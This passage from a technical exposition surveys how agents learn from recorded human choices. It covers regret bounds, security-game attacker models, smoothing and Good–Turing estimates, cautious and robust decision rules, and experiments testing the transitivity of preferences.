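If the person ignores the action, the two distances are equal and the earlier inequality comes back. Otherwise the model has to be accurate both at the best action, a*, and at the action the agent takes, â. The agent doesn't know a* beforehand, so it needs a good estimate for every action that might be best. With separate counts for each of the four tickets, it may need 1,015 trips per ticket to keep its regret below 0.1 with 95% confidence, where 1,015 trips in all used to be enough. (The flexible ticket needs none, since it is worth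 0.45 whatever the commuter does.)

A model can be accurate on nearly all of the recorded choices and still lead to a very bad decision. Suppose a shop recommends product A or product B to each customer, and a sale is worth 1. The shop's model of customers' choices ignores which product was recommended.

| Recommendation | Share of the record | True chance of a sale | Model's estimate | L1 distance |
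|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 1% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

The model predicts no advantage from B, so the shop stays with A and earns 0.10 per customer instead of 0.90. The L1 distance averaged over the record is 0.016, and putting that average into the central inequality would suggest a regret of at most 0.016. The actual regret is 0.80, exactly half of 0 + 1.6.

Counting sales of B separately would have exposed the error even with ten records, but would have given no estimate with no records of B. The error also doesn't correct itself, because a shop that underestimates B keeps collecting data about A. If the model had overestimated B, the shop would have switched to B and noticed that it sold less than predicted.

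### Learning how attackers respond to patrols

In a security game, a defender has to protect many targets, such as airport terminals or areas of a wildlife park, with only a few patrols. The defender's action is a coverage, meaning the probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks a target.

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, study how to learn the attacker's response from past coverages and attacks. They score a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target the attacker chose. Their bounds give the number of attacks after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, a fitted model's expected loss is within α of the lowest in its model class.

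One class is a version of the logit formula, in which the probability of attacking target i is proportional to exp(w·cᵢ + vᵢ). Here cᵢ is the target's coverage, vᵢ is its attractiveness, and the weight w is normally negative because attackers avoid guarded targets. For T targets, a sufficient number of attacks is of order

(log(1/δ) + T log(T/α)) / α².

The other class assumes only that the attacker's response changes gradually with the coverage. The term T log(T/α) then becomes T^(T+1)/α^T. With ten targets and α = 0.1, this increases the term from about 46 to 10²¹.

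Even the smaller bound, with its constants included, requires far more data than anyone could realistically collect. If the exponents span a range of 10, the full theorem requires about 650 million attacks in this example for 95% confidence. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park recorded 655 attacks in all of 2012. The bounds are useful mainly for showing how the amount of data required grows with the number of targets.

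To bound lost utility, Sinha and colleagues first convert log loss into an L1 distance. A model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by S, the average relative entropy between the two. S is at most α plus the average relative entropy for the best model in the class. By Markov's inequality, the relative entropy exceeds S^(2/3) for at most a fraction S^(1/3) of the coverages in the data. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 distance for the other coverages is at most √2·S^(1/3). If S is 0.001, for example, the L1 distance is at most about 0.14 for at least 90% of coverages.

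This approach needs a lot of data. Because α shrinks like 1/√n, halving the guaranteed L1 distance takes about 64 times as many attacks, even if the model class contains the true response. With a simple count, halving the distance takes four times as many.

The best coverage might also be among the 10% for which the model is wrong. Sinha and colleagues therefore add assumptions. Both the true response and the model's prediction must change gradually with the coverage. In addition, a share of more than Δ = S^(1/3) of the coverages in the data must lie within a small distance r of the best coverage, and likewise for the coverage that the model recommends. Since the model is inaccurate on at most a share Δ, each of these neighbourhoods contains some coverage where it is accurate, and gradual change extends that accuracy to the two points that matter. For payoffs of size at most 1, the lost utility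 is then at most

2√2·Δ + (K + 6K̂ + 1)·r,

where K and K̂ limit how fast the true response and the model's exponents can change. The first term is the sum of two L1 distances, one near the best action and one near the action taken. With S = 0.001 it is 0.28.

The extra assumptions explain why, in earlier work, models that predicted attacks well did not reliably produce good defences. In the extreme case, where the defender has always used a single poor coverage, a model can predict attacks under that coverage almost perfectly and be wrong about every other one, including the best. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording attacks against many different coverages rather than many attacks against a few.

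Their experiments measured only prediction. On the Ugandan data, the 99th-percentile error across test splits fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the records to 1.80 with all of them. This is a 36% drop, whereas an error proportional to 1/√n would have halved. The more flexible class predicted the number of attacks in each area with an error of 2.15, compared with 2.90 for the standard logit formula. It did worse on cleaner data from online participants, which included only 16 different coverages.

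### Training the model for the decision

If some errors matter more than others, a defender can train the model to avoid the ones that matter most. The usual two-stage method fits the most accurate model and then optimises against it. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) compares this method with game-focused training, which adjusts the model to raise the defender's estimated payoff.

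They start with two targets, one patrol and a perfectly rational attacker who values target A at 0.7 and target B at 0.3. The defender has to estimate these values, and does best against the estimate by covering each target with a probability equal to its estimated value. The attacker then strikes the target that the defender underrated. The table compares two estimates that are both off by 0.1.

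| Estimated values of A and B | Target attacked | Chance that the attack succeeds | Loss if both targets are worth 1 to the defender | Loss if the defender's values match the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | B | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | A | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The two models are equally accurate, but when the defender values both targets equally, she loses twice as much using one as using the other. Perrault and colleagues prove that the ratio of the losses is, in general, (z + e)/(1 − z + e), where z is the attacker's value for the preferred target and e is the error, as long as e is not too large. When the defender's values match the attacker's, the other model leads to the larger loss. The defender therefore can't tell from an accuracy score which kind of error is preferable, because that depends on her payoffs.

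Sometimes a large error in the estimate does less harm than a small one. With three targets that the attacker values at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the best coverage for a defender who values them equally is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Estimating the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leads to the same coverage, even though it gives the third target no value. An estimate of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 is much closer, but it moves some of the patrol to the third target and raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.53.

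Game-focused training requires knowing how the attacker would have responded to coverages the defender never used. Perrault and colleagues use the logit formula to predict this. A defender who already knows the weight w can infer the targets' relative attractiveness from the observed attack shares, then predict the response to any other coverage. This works only because attackers are inconsistent. A perfectly rational attacker would strike the same target every time, revealing nothing about how the others rank. Learning w requires attack records from different coverages.

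In simulations, game-focused training did better when data were scarce and the targets had many features, and the two-stage method caught up as the data increased. On data from human participants, the largest advantages of game-focused training over a two-stage model tuned for small samples were 33% with 8 targets and 66% with 24 targets, the latter in an experiment with a single recorded attack per training game. With 8 targets, the advantage was borderline statistically significant, and it disappeared with fewer than 10 training games.

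The game-focused models predicted attacks less accurately in the human experiments, with a log loss 2–20% higher. In simulations, Perrault and colleagues found that the errors were smaller on targets that contributed a lot to the defender's payoff and larger on the rest. This supports the idea behind the method, but no new participants faced the new patrols. The payoffs in the human experiments come from a logit model fitted to the recorded attacks, so the test relies on the same formula as the training.

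### Learning by trying actions

Unlike a defender with only an old record, an agent that is still acting can fill gaps in its data by trying actions whose effects it doesn't know, but it bears the loss when they turn out badly.

In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) consider a healthcare provider that pays a patient to take medicine regularly. In each period, the provider offers a payment for every option, and the patient picks the option with the highest sum of private value and payment. The provider sees the choice and its own payoff, but never the patient's private values, s(x).

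Each choice rules out some possibilities. If the patient picks option x under payments π, then s(x) + π(x) ≥ s(y) + π(y) for every other option y. The provider's estimate is any list of values that satisfies all the inequalities so far. Repeating the same payments only repeats the same inequalities, so the provider sometimes offers random ones. A list that is wrong by β about some option then conflicts with the patient's next choice with probability at least cβ², for some constant c. After m random offers,

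Pr(error > β) ≤ (2ρ/β)^k · exp(−c(m − 1)β²),

where k is the number of options and ρ is the range of possible values. Offers that the provider makes for profit do not count towards m. The constant c also falls by more than half with each extra option in the proof, so the guarantee weakens quickly as options are added.

In most periods, the provider offers the smallest payment that it expects to work, plus a safety margin for its own error. Dogan and colleagues state that its total regret over T periods, compared with a provider that knows all the values, is of order √(T log T). Their printed schedule does not seem to support this rate. The provider makes a random offer in period t with probability m₀/t, which for m₀ = 4 means only about 50 random offers in a million periods. The safety margin therefore shrinks very slowly, and since the provider pays it almost every time, total regret grows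 nearly in proportion to T. About T^(2/3) random offers would balance the loss from experimenting against the loss from the margin and reduce the regret to order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

A person who knows that someone is learning from their choices may also choose differently. In an example from Dogan and colleagues, a person values three options at 0, 4 and 3, and the provider values them at 1, 8 and 2. Both prefer the middle option, so the provider doesn't need to pay the person to choose it. But if the person acts as though the third option were worth 9.5, the provider has to pay 5.5 to get them to choose the middle one. The person's payoff rises from 4 to 9.5, and the provider's falls from 8 to 2.5. The choices fit the pretended values perfectly, so further observation can't reveal the deception. The person would have to know the provider's payoffs and method to gain the most from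 this, which Dogan and colleagues consider unusual in practice.

### Learning when to trust an AI system

A learner doesn't need to experiment if it sees the outcome whatever it decides. For example, doctors often decide whether to start antibiotics before the laboratory result arrives, and the result then shows whether they decided correctly. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person who makes such yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI system. Here the person is the learner. Before each decision, the person has some confidence h that the answer is yes, and sees the system's confidence b.

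Without further assumptions, every pair of confidence values is a separate situation and needs its own count. If there are |H| possible values of h and |B| of b, Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that for any way of learning, there is some case in which total regret over T decisions is at least of order

√(|H|·|B|·T).

The problem becomes easier if the two confidences are aligned, meaning that the chance of a yes never falls when both rise. The best policy is then to say yes whenever b is above a cut-off that depends on h. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers all cut-offs at once, so the regret bound no longer depends on the number of values b can take, and regret is at most of order √(|H|·T·log T). With 4 levels of human confidence and 100 levels of AI confidence, the factor in front of √T falls from 20 to 2, ignoring the logarithm and constants. When |H| is small enough compared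 with (log T)², the bound improves to order √(T log T).

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on records from two studies in which people made predictions with AI advice. None of the datasets was perfectly aligned, but learning a cut-off led to less regret than keeping separate counts in all but one. In the exception, people judged from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, and the chance of a yes did not rise steadily with the system's confidence. In all these tests, an algorithm learned by replaying the records, so the results do not show that people learn faster from an aligned system.

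Often the outcome is visible only if the decision is yes. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it. The lower bound still applies in these cases, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment would help.

### People who are still learning what they want

A person may also be learning which option is best while the agent watches. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who suggests an option in each round and a robot that decides which option to take. The robot sees the suggestions but not the payoff, which only the person sees.

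If the person already knows the options and merely wavers, helping is easy. Suppose the suggestions are independent draws and the best option is the most frequent. A robot that always takes the most frequent suggestion so far then has a total regret of at most

Σ gap(x) / (√f* − √f(x))²,

however long it continues. Here f(x) is the frequency of option x, f* is that of the best option, gap(x) is the value lost by taking x, and the sum runs over all the options except the best. For a commuter who suggests the three trains with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values them at 10, 8 and 5, the limit is about 153. The commuter alone would lose 1.60 a day and pass that total after 96 days.

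The same rule can fail permanently when the person is learning. Suppose a familiar route is worth 0.5 and a new one is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A person who tries the new route once and is unlucky may go back to suggesting the familiar one. Once the robot's count also favours the familiar route, neither of them tries the new one again, and every later trip loses 0.2 on average. Further records don't correct the mistake, because they only reflect the person's early bad luck. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a greedy learner, who always suggests whatever has worked best so far.

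The robot can solve this problem by experimenting on the person's behalf. If it keeps trying every option, but less and less often, a person who most often suggests the option with the best average so far will eventually suggest the best option most often. Even a person who learns badly can be easy to help. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure does poorly alone, but the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last round succeeded. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, such a person had a regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

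In the same simulations, robots that treated learners as experts who sometimes choose wrongly made things worse for four of the five kinds of learner. For one kind, help based on the right model of learning raised the total payoff by 2.13, while help that ignored the learning reduced it by 3.95. Help based on a wrong model of learning could also do harm. All the people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows which learning rule real people follow.

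A provider that pays people who are still learning faces a similar difficulty, because their choices no longer reliably show which option they value most. Their errors and experiments add directly to the provider's regret. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) prove that this regret can still grow more slowly than T if people's errors become rare quickly enough.

An agent can also choose what the person learns. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that selects medical tests for a doctor, who then makes the prediction. Suppose the correct weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its correct weight to the average squared error, while using it adds the square of the error in the doctor's weight. For a single patient,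 the algorithm should leave out the first test, even though it is the most informative. The average squared error is then 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if the doctor uses all three.

Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. Without the first test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns the weight of the test that the algorithm withholds. After three patients, the total error is 0.2725 without the first test and 0.2525 with it.

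Noti and colleagues prove that, even when the doctor learns more slowly, an optimal plan can use the same set of tests for every patient. If a test is worth teaching, the algorithm should therefore include it from the start. The best set becomes more informative as the doctor learns faster or as the algorithm gives more weight to future patients. Errors in the algorithm's estimates of the doctor's beliefs cause limited loss because, as with the plug-in rule, choosing wrongly between nearly equal tests loses little value.

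## Can a better estimate or a more cautious rule reduce the loss?

An agent can change the plug-in rule by correcting the counts, or by keeping them and penalizing actions whose value is uncertain. Each change helps in some situations and hurts in others. In the train example, both do harm, ranging from slight to serious.

### Options that the record never showed

*Concentration Bounds for Unigram Language Models* (Drukh and Mansour, 2005) gives the example of a graduate seminar with ten students: Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dan, Eve, Frank, two Georges and two Henries. If we count the names in this list to estimate how common each first name is in the university, we get 0.2 for George, 0.1 for Alice and 0 for Michael. Counting always gives an estimate of zero for the missing mass, which is the total true probability of the options that don't appear in the sample.

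Estimating an unseen option's probability as zero can be a small error or an enormous one, depending on the measure. If the true probability is 0.001, the zero adds 0.001 to the L1 distance but makes the relative entropy D(p‖p̂) infinite. For an agent that has to act, the damage depends on the payoffs. An option with a probability of 0.03 is missing from a record of 100 choices about 5% of the time. When it is missing, the plug-in rule gives it no weight, even if it would make some action disastrous.

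The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of observations whose option appears exactly once in the record. Six of the ten names appear once, so the estimate is 0.6. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German Enigma ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the method, but Good later forgot the details.

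One justification is to set aside each observation in turn and check whether its option appears among the others. The option is missing from the others only if it occurs once in the whole record. The share of such observations therefore estimates how often the next choice would be an option not yet seen, and on average it equals the missing mass of a sample with n − 1 observations.

The missing mass of a particular sample is also close to its mean. McAllester and Ortiz prove in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* that, for n observations and any number of options, the missing mass exceeds its mean by at least ε with probability at most exp(−nε²). With 95% confidence, the excess is at most 0.17 for 100 observations and 0.017 for 10,000. The error of the Good–Turing estimate is also of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, as *NOVA* (2026) notes,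 so an estimate of 0.6 from ten names is rough.

The method extends to options seen j times: their total probability is estimated as (j + 1)·F/n, where F is the number of options seen exactly j + 1 times. This works well for small j and badly for large j. In the record of 44, 34 and 22 trips, the morning train appears 44 times and no train appears exactly 45 times, so the estimate for the morning train is zero. Drukh and Mansour recommend Good–Turing for rare options and plain counts for frequent ones. *Good—Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is of order √j/n when j is at most half of n, and that it stays of this order if the agent also counts near-duplicates, such as search queries with a typing error.

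### Adding one to every count

Good–Turing estimates a total, but it doesn't divide that total among the unseen options. Smoothing gives every option some probability. The oldest method is Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count:

estimate for x = (number of times x was chosen + 1) / (n + k).

Suppose the assistant has seen only ten trips: six in the morning, four at noon and none in the evening. About 11% of commuters like this one would have no evening trips in a record of ten.

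| Train | True probability | Raw count | Add-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.5 | 0.600 | 7/13 = 0.538 |
| Noon | 0.3 | 0.400 | 5/13 = 0.385 |
| Evening | 0.2 | 0.000 | 1/13 = 0.077 |
| L1 distance | | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Relative entropy D(p‖estimate) | | infinite | 0.08 |

Good–Turing fails here because no train appears exactly once, which makes the estimated missing mass zero. It works better when there are many options.

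With many options, adding one can be far too much. If the university has 1,000 possible first names, the add-one rule assigns 98% of the probability to names outside the seminar. Mourtada proposes adding the number of distinct options seen divided by k instead. For the seminar this is 8/1,000, and those names get 44%.

### How accurate can a smoothed estimate be?

On average, the relative entropy from p to the add-one estimate is at most ln(1 + (k − 1)/(n + 1)), which is 0.17 for the commuter after ten trips. In *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, Orlitsky and Suresh (2015) cite the lowest worst-case average that any estimator can achieve, which is about (k − 1)/(2n) when n is much larger than k. The add-one estimate's worst-case average is within a factor of two of that.

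Guarantees with high confidence are harder to get. Mourtada proves that, apart from a constant factor, the add-one rule's relative entropy exceeds

(k + ln(1/δ) · ln ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at most δ. No estimate that ignores δ can improve on this order if it also achieves an error of order k/n in ordinary samples. An agent that wants more confidence should smooth more, adding ln(1/δ)/k to each count whenever this is larger than one. For three trains, that means adding one when δ is 0.05 and 4.6 when δ is one in a million. The order of the error is then

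(k + ln k · ln(1/δ)) / n,

and Mourtada proves that no method can do better.

The factor ln k comes from unseen options. Suppose one person always chooses the first option, and another chooses one particular alternative with probability ln(1/δ)/n and the first option otherwise. With probability about δ, the second person's record contains only the first option, so the agent can't tell the two people apart. The agent must reserve a little probability for the alternatives and divide it among all k − 1 of them, so the one the second person sometimes chooses gets very little.

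Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, independently found the same lower bound. They point out that it is larger than the corresponding bound for squared total variation distance, (k + ln(1/δ))/n, which raw counts achieve. The difference is rarely large. With 1,000 options and δ = 0.05, ln k · ln(1/δ) is about 21, while k is 1,000.

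They also show that rare options cause the whole difference. If every option has a probability of at least 32·ln(k/δ)/n, raw counts achieve the better rate in relative entropy too. With δ = 0.05, the commuter's options meet this condition from 656 trips onwards. An agent can't check the condition because it doesn't know the probabilities.

Correcting the counts can also greatly reduce the L1 distance for particular people. In *Instance Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions*, Valiant and Valiant describe a record of 100,000 choices in which about 1,000 options each appear roughly 100 times, give or take 10. Chance alone would produce that much variation, so the true probabilities must be almost equal. Replacing the counts with equal probabilities reduces the L1 distance from about 0.1 to less than 0.01. Their algorithm first estimates the list of probabilities, without deciding which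 option has which, and then assigns them. For large n, its expected L1 distance is nearly as small as that of the best method that is given the true list.

### When smoothing changes the action

The add-one estimate is a weighted average of the observed shares and equal probabilities for all options, with weight k/(n + k) on the equal probabilities. An action's estimated value is therefore a weighted average, with the same weights, of its estimate from raw counts and its plain average payoff over all options. If two actions have the same plain average, smoothing cannot change which one ranks higher.

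All three bookings have a plain average of 1/3, so smoothing never makes the assistant switch from one train to another. It can only affect the comparison with the flexible ticket. After 100 trips, it changes the decision only if exactly 45 were in the morning. Smoothing then lowers the estimate for the morning ticket from 0.45 to 46/103, or 0.447, and the assistant mistakenly buys the flexible ticket. This happens in 4.8% of records and raises the average regret from 0.0069 to 0.0093. The add-one rule improves most estimates after ten trips, but here it lowers the estimated value of the best action.

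Smoothing affects the decision more when a rare option has a large payoff. In the insurance example, where doing nothing is best, raw counts lead the agent to sell after 100 ordinary choices. The add-one rule estimates the rare choice's probability as 1/102, about ten times the true value of 1/1,000, so the agent buys instead and loses just as much on average. After 1,000 choices, smoothing helps the agent correctly do nothing in 74% of records, compared with 37% using raw counts.

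Good–Turing also corrects the estimated value of the bet that someone designed after seeing 1,200 choices, which covers the options that appear at least twice in the record. Raw counts give the bet a value of 0.70, but its true value is 0.34. A typical record has about 361 options that appear once and 217 that appear twice, so Good–Turing assigns a probability of 361/1,200 = 0.30 to the unseen options and 2 × 217/1,200 = 0.36 to those seen once. That leaves 0.34 for the options the bet covers, so an agent that uses this estimate keeps its safe 0.60 instead of taking the bet.

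### Fitting a rule with a few parameters

Unlike these corrections, a parametric choice rule uses information about what the options are. Suppose the assistant assumes that Luce's rule holds and that each train is r times as attractive as the one before it, so the three values are 1, r and r². It then has to estimate only r instead of two free probabilities, which reduces the sampling error.

The assumption is slightly wrong for this commuter, because the noon train is 0.60 times as likely as the morning train but the evening train is 0.67 times as likely as the noon train. Even with unlimited data, the best fit is r = 0.63, which gives probabilities of 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195, at an L1 distance of 0.021 from the true probabilities.

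| Recorded trips | Average L1 distance, counting | Average L1 distance, one-parameter fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| 1,400 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

The fit is more accurate up to about 1,400 trips, and counting is more accurate after that. (The figures use the normal approximation.)

The more accurate model still doesn't lead to better decisions here. After 100 trips, an assistant that uses the fit buys the flexible ticket by mistake in about 17% of records, compared with 14% for one that uses counting. The bias moves the estimate for the morning train, the only estimate that affects the choice, closer to 0.45. With more trips, the assistant ends up buying the morning ticket under either method. If the flexible ticket were worth 0.497, however, an assistant using the fit would eventually buy it every time, with a permanent loss of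 only 0.003 per trip.

The advantage of a parametric rule is much greater when there are many options. A correct rule with d parameters has an average L1 distance of at most about √(d/n), and a rule with bias b has at most about b + √(d/n). For counting, the bound is √((k − 1)/n). The two are equal at

n = ((√(k − 1) − √d) / b)².

Suppose a shop describes 1,000 products by nine features and fits a rule that has a bias of 0.1. With 1,000 observations, the bound is 0.19 for the fitted rule and 1.00 for counting. The fitted rule has the lower bound until about 82,000 observations, after which counting does.

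An agent can combine counting with a fitted rule by smoothing the counts towards the rule's probabilities instead of towards equal probabilities. For example, it can add 100 imaginary choices divided in the fitted proportions. The fit dominates the estimate when the record is short, and its bias fades as real choices accumulate.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

The other way to change the plug-in rule is to keep the estimate but act more cautiously. For each action a, the agent calculates a margin of error w(a) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated value V̂(a) is within w(a) of the true value V(a). It then takes the action with the highest lower confidence bound, V̂(a) − w(a).

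Write â for the action this rule takes and a* for the best one. If all the margins hold,

V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − w(â) ≥ V̂(a*) − w(a*) ≥ V(a*) − 2w(a*).

The outer steps use the margins of error, and the middle one holds because the agent took the action with the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most 2w(a*), however uncertain the other actions are. The plug-in rule's bound is w(a*) + w(â), so poor data on an inferior action that happens to look good can increase its regret. The same steps work with any action in place of a*, so the cautious agent does nearly as well as it would by taking any action for which it has plenty of data.

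*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) notes that subtracting the margin of error from each action's estimate doesn't change the choice if the margin is the same for every action. The cautious rule differs from picking the highest estimate only when the agent knows more about some actions than others.

In the train example, the assistant knows exactly what the flexible ticket is worth. After 100 trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives each of the three bookings a margin of 0.155, with joint confidence of 95%. The assistant books the morning train only if its observed share is above 0.605, which takes at least 61 morning trips. In 98% of records there are fewer, and the assistant buys the flexible ticket. Its average regret is therefore 0.049, about seven times that of the plug-in rule. It would need about 960 trips to book the morning train half the time,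 and about 2,250 to do so 95% of the time.

The cautious rule does better for a commuter whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The flexible ticket is best for this commuter, and the cautious assistant almost always buys it. The plug-in rule books the morning train in about 18% of records and loses 0.009 on average. Compared with the plug-in rule, the cautious rule therefore loses 0.009 less with this commuter but 0.042 more with the other.

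### The same rule as a worst case

An agent can also be cautious by using a distributionally robust rule, which guards against the worst distribution that fits the record. The agent considers every distribution within an L1 distance r of p̂, finds each action's lowest expected payoff over that set, and takes the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

To find the worst case within an L1 distance of r, the agent moves r/2 of the probability from the options with the highest payoffs to the option with the lowest. For a booking that pays 1 or 0, this lowers the estimated value by r/2, as long as the observed share of the outcome that pays 1 is at least r/2. The flexible ticket pays the same on every train, so its value stays at 0.45.

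If we set r using the bound over sets of options, it is 0.31 after 100 trips, and the reduction is 0.155. This equals the margin of error above because both bounds divide the failure probability among six events. The two cautious rules therefore lead to the same ticket for every record.

The robust rule has a similar guarantee. If p is in the set, every other distribution in the set is within 2r of p. The worst-case value of a* is therefore below its true value by at most r times the payoff range of a* alone, and the regret is also at most r times that range. If the best action has the same payoff whatever the person chooses, the regret is zero.

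### When caution pays

Caution helps most when some actions have far more data than others. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a best action that always pays 0.5 and inferior ones that pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the record contains 990 trials of the best action and one trial of each of ten inferior ones. There is a 94% chance that at least one inferior action paid 1 on its single trial, in which case the plug-in rule chooses such an action and loses 0.25 on average. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.06 for the best action and 1.74 for each of the others, so the cautious rule chooses the best action.

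Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every sample size from 500 up. The cautious rule's average regret is at most of order √(C/n), up to logarithmic factors, where 1/C is the best action's share of the record. If that share is above one half, a simpler rule does better: ignore the payoffs and take the most frequently recorded action. The regret of this rule shrinks exponentially with n.

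Rare, very large losses also favour caution. In the insurance example, the robust rule moves 0.136 of the probability after 100 ordinary choices. Selling then has a worst-case value of about −270 and buying has one of −2, so an agent that knows the payoffs in advance correctly does nothing.

The same agent would also refuse profitable sales. If the rare choice happened only once in 10,000 times, selling would gain 0.80 on average, but the agent would refuse until it had about 11.5 million observations. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's would reduce the number of observations needed to about 11,000 if the agent knew the variance.

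Whether a cautious rule is better depends partly on how we judge rules. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares the plug-in and cautious rules with an optimistic one, which adds the margin of error instead of subtracting it. For any fixed numbers of observations per action, all three are close to the best possible in the worst case. The cautious rule does best when the record includes plenty of data on a good action, and the optimistic rule does best when it covers only bad ones. Having plenty of data on a good action is the more common situation when there are many actions, so Xiao and colleagues see some reason to prefer caution. They also prove that no rule is close to the best possible in every individual case.

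An agent with reliable prior beliefs about people has less reason to be cautious. To get the most value on average, it should take the action with the highest expected value under its updated beliefs, and a penalty for uncertainty can only lead it away from that action. In simulations in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), the rule without a penalty did better on average over problems drawn from the prior. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue against caution even for an agent that wants to keep its regret low with high confidence, because an agent that avoids an uncertain action has a large regret if that action turns out to be very good. They recommend minimising a bound on regret directly, which can mean choosing at random among several actions.

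### Collecting more observations first

The assistant could also buy flexible tickets until it has enough data. With four tickets, 819 trips are enough to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The assistant already has data from 100 trips, so it would buy flexible tickets for the other 719, losing 0.05 each time, or about 36 in total. If it instead followed the plug-in rule and updated its counts after every trip, it would lose only about 1 over those 719 trips. Waiting gives it no extra information, because it sees which train the commuter takes regardless of which ticket it buys.

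An agent that learns about an action only by taking it faces a different trade-off. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) studies agents that start with a record and then keep acting. In one of its cases, a cautious rule that does not take the best action at the start never takes it. An optimistic rule has the best worst-case regret because it tries actions it knows little about.

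The shop sells to 10% of customers when it recommends product A and to 90% when it recommends product B. If it has 990 records for A and two for B, both of them sales, the lower bound for B is below zero, so a cautious shop recommends A. It then loses 0.80 of a sale per customer and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Recommending B to three more customers would lose at most 0.3 of a sale on average, even if B never sold.

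## Which errors remain however many choices are observed?

The shop that underrates product B only lacks data, so it can correct its estimate by recommending B a few more times. Other errors don't shrink with more data. Every guarantee so far assumes that the recorded choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the agent knows what each outcome is worth to the person. If either assumption fails, the agent may have to change what it records or how it counts.

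### Asking the same question again and again

Psychologists have tested the assumption of independent draws by giving people the same choice many times. In Amos Tversky's classic 1969 experiment, eight people chose between gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning it. Each person saw all ten possible pairs of five gambles 20 times, mixed with other choices that made earlier answers hard to remember. Each person made 400 choices in all, over five weekly sessions.

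Tversky studied transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He found people whose majority choices formed a circle, and concluded that they broke the rule. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that someone whose preferences are always transitive can produce the same circle. In their example, a professor always meets a student at the nearer of two places, but teaches in a different building on each of her three teaching days, Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Over time, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. Her choice shares combine three situations, much as the commuter's combine days with and without a dentist's appointment.

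Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students. Tversky had kept only the eight of his 18 volunteers who seemed prone to intransitive choices, but this time everyone took part. Each student made about 800 choices in a single session, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 sets of answers, only two departed significantly from what a mixture of transitive rankings could produce, and both came from the same student. A test with a 5% error rate would reject two or three of the 54 by chance.

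This analysis treats a student's 20 answers to the same question as independent draws with a fixed probability. Birnbaum (2011) disputed this assumption in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* by comparing every pair of the 20 rounds of answers to Tversky's gambles. If the draws were independent and the probabilities fixed, rounds far apart in time would agree as often as neighbouring ones, but for 15 of the 18 students they agreed less often.

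In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) turned this idea into two significance tests. A computer shuffled the 20 answers to each question 100,000 times to see how unusual the original order was. Eight of the 18 students failed at least one of the tests, whereas chance alone would produce about one failure per test. One student gave the answer coded 1 in 19 of 40 choices during the first four rounds and in 145 of 160 choices after that, so the share over the whole session, 0.82, is wrong for both periods.

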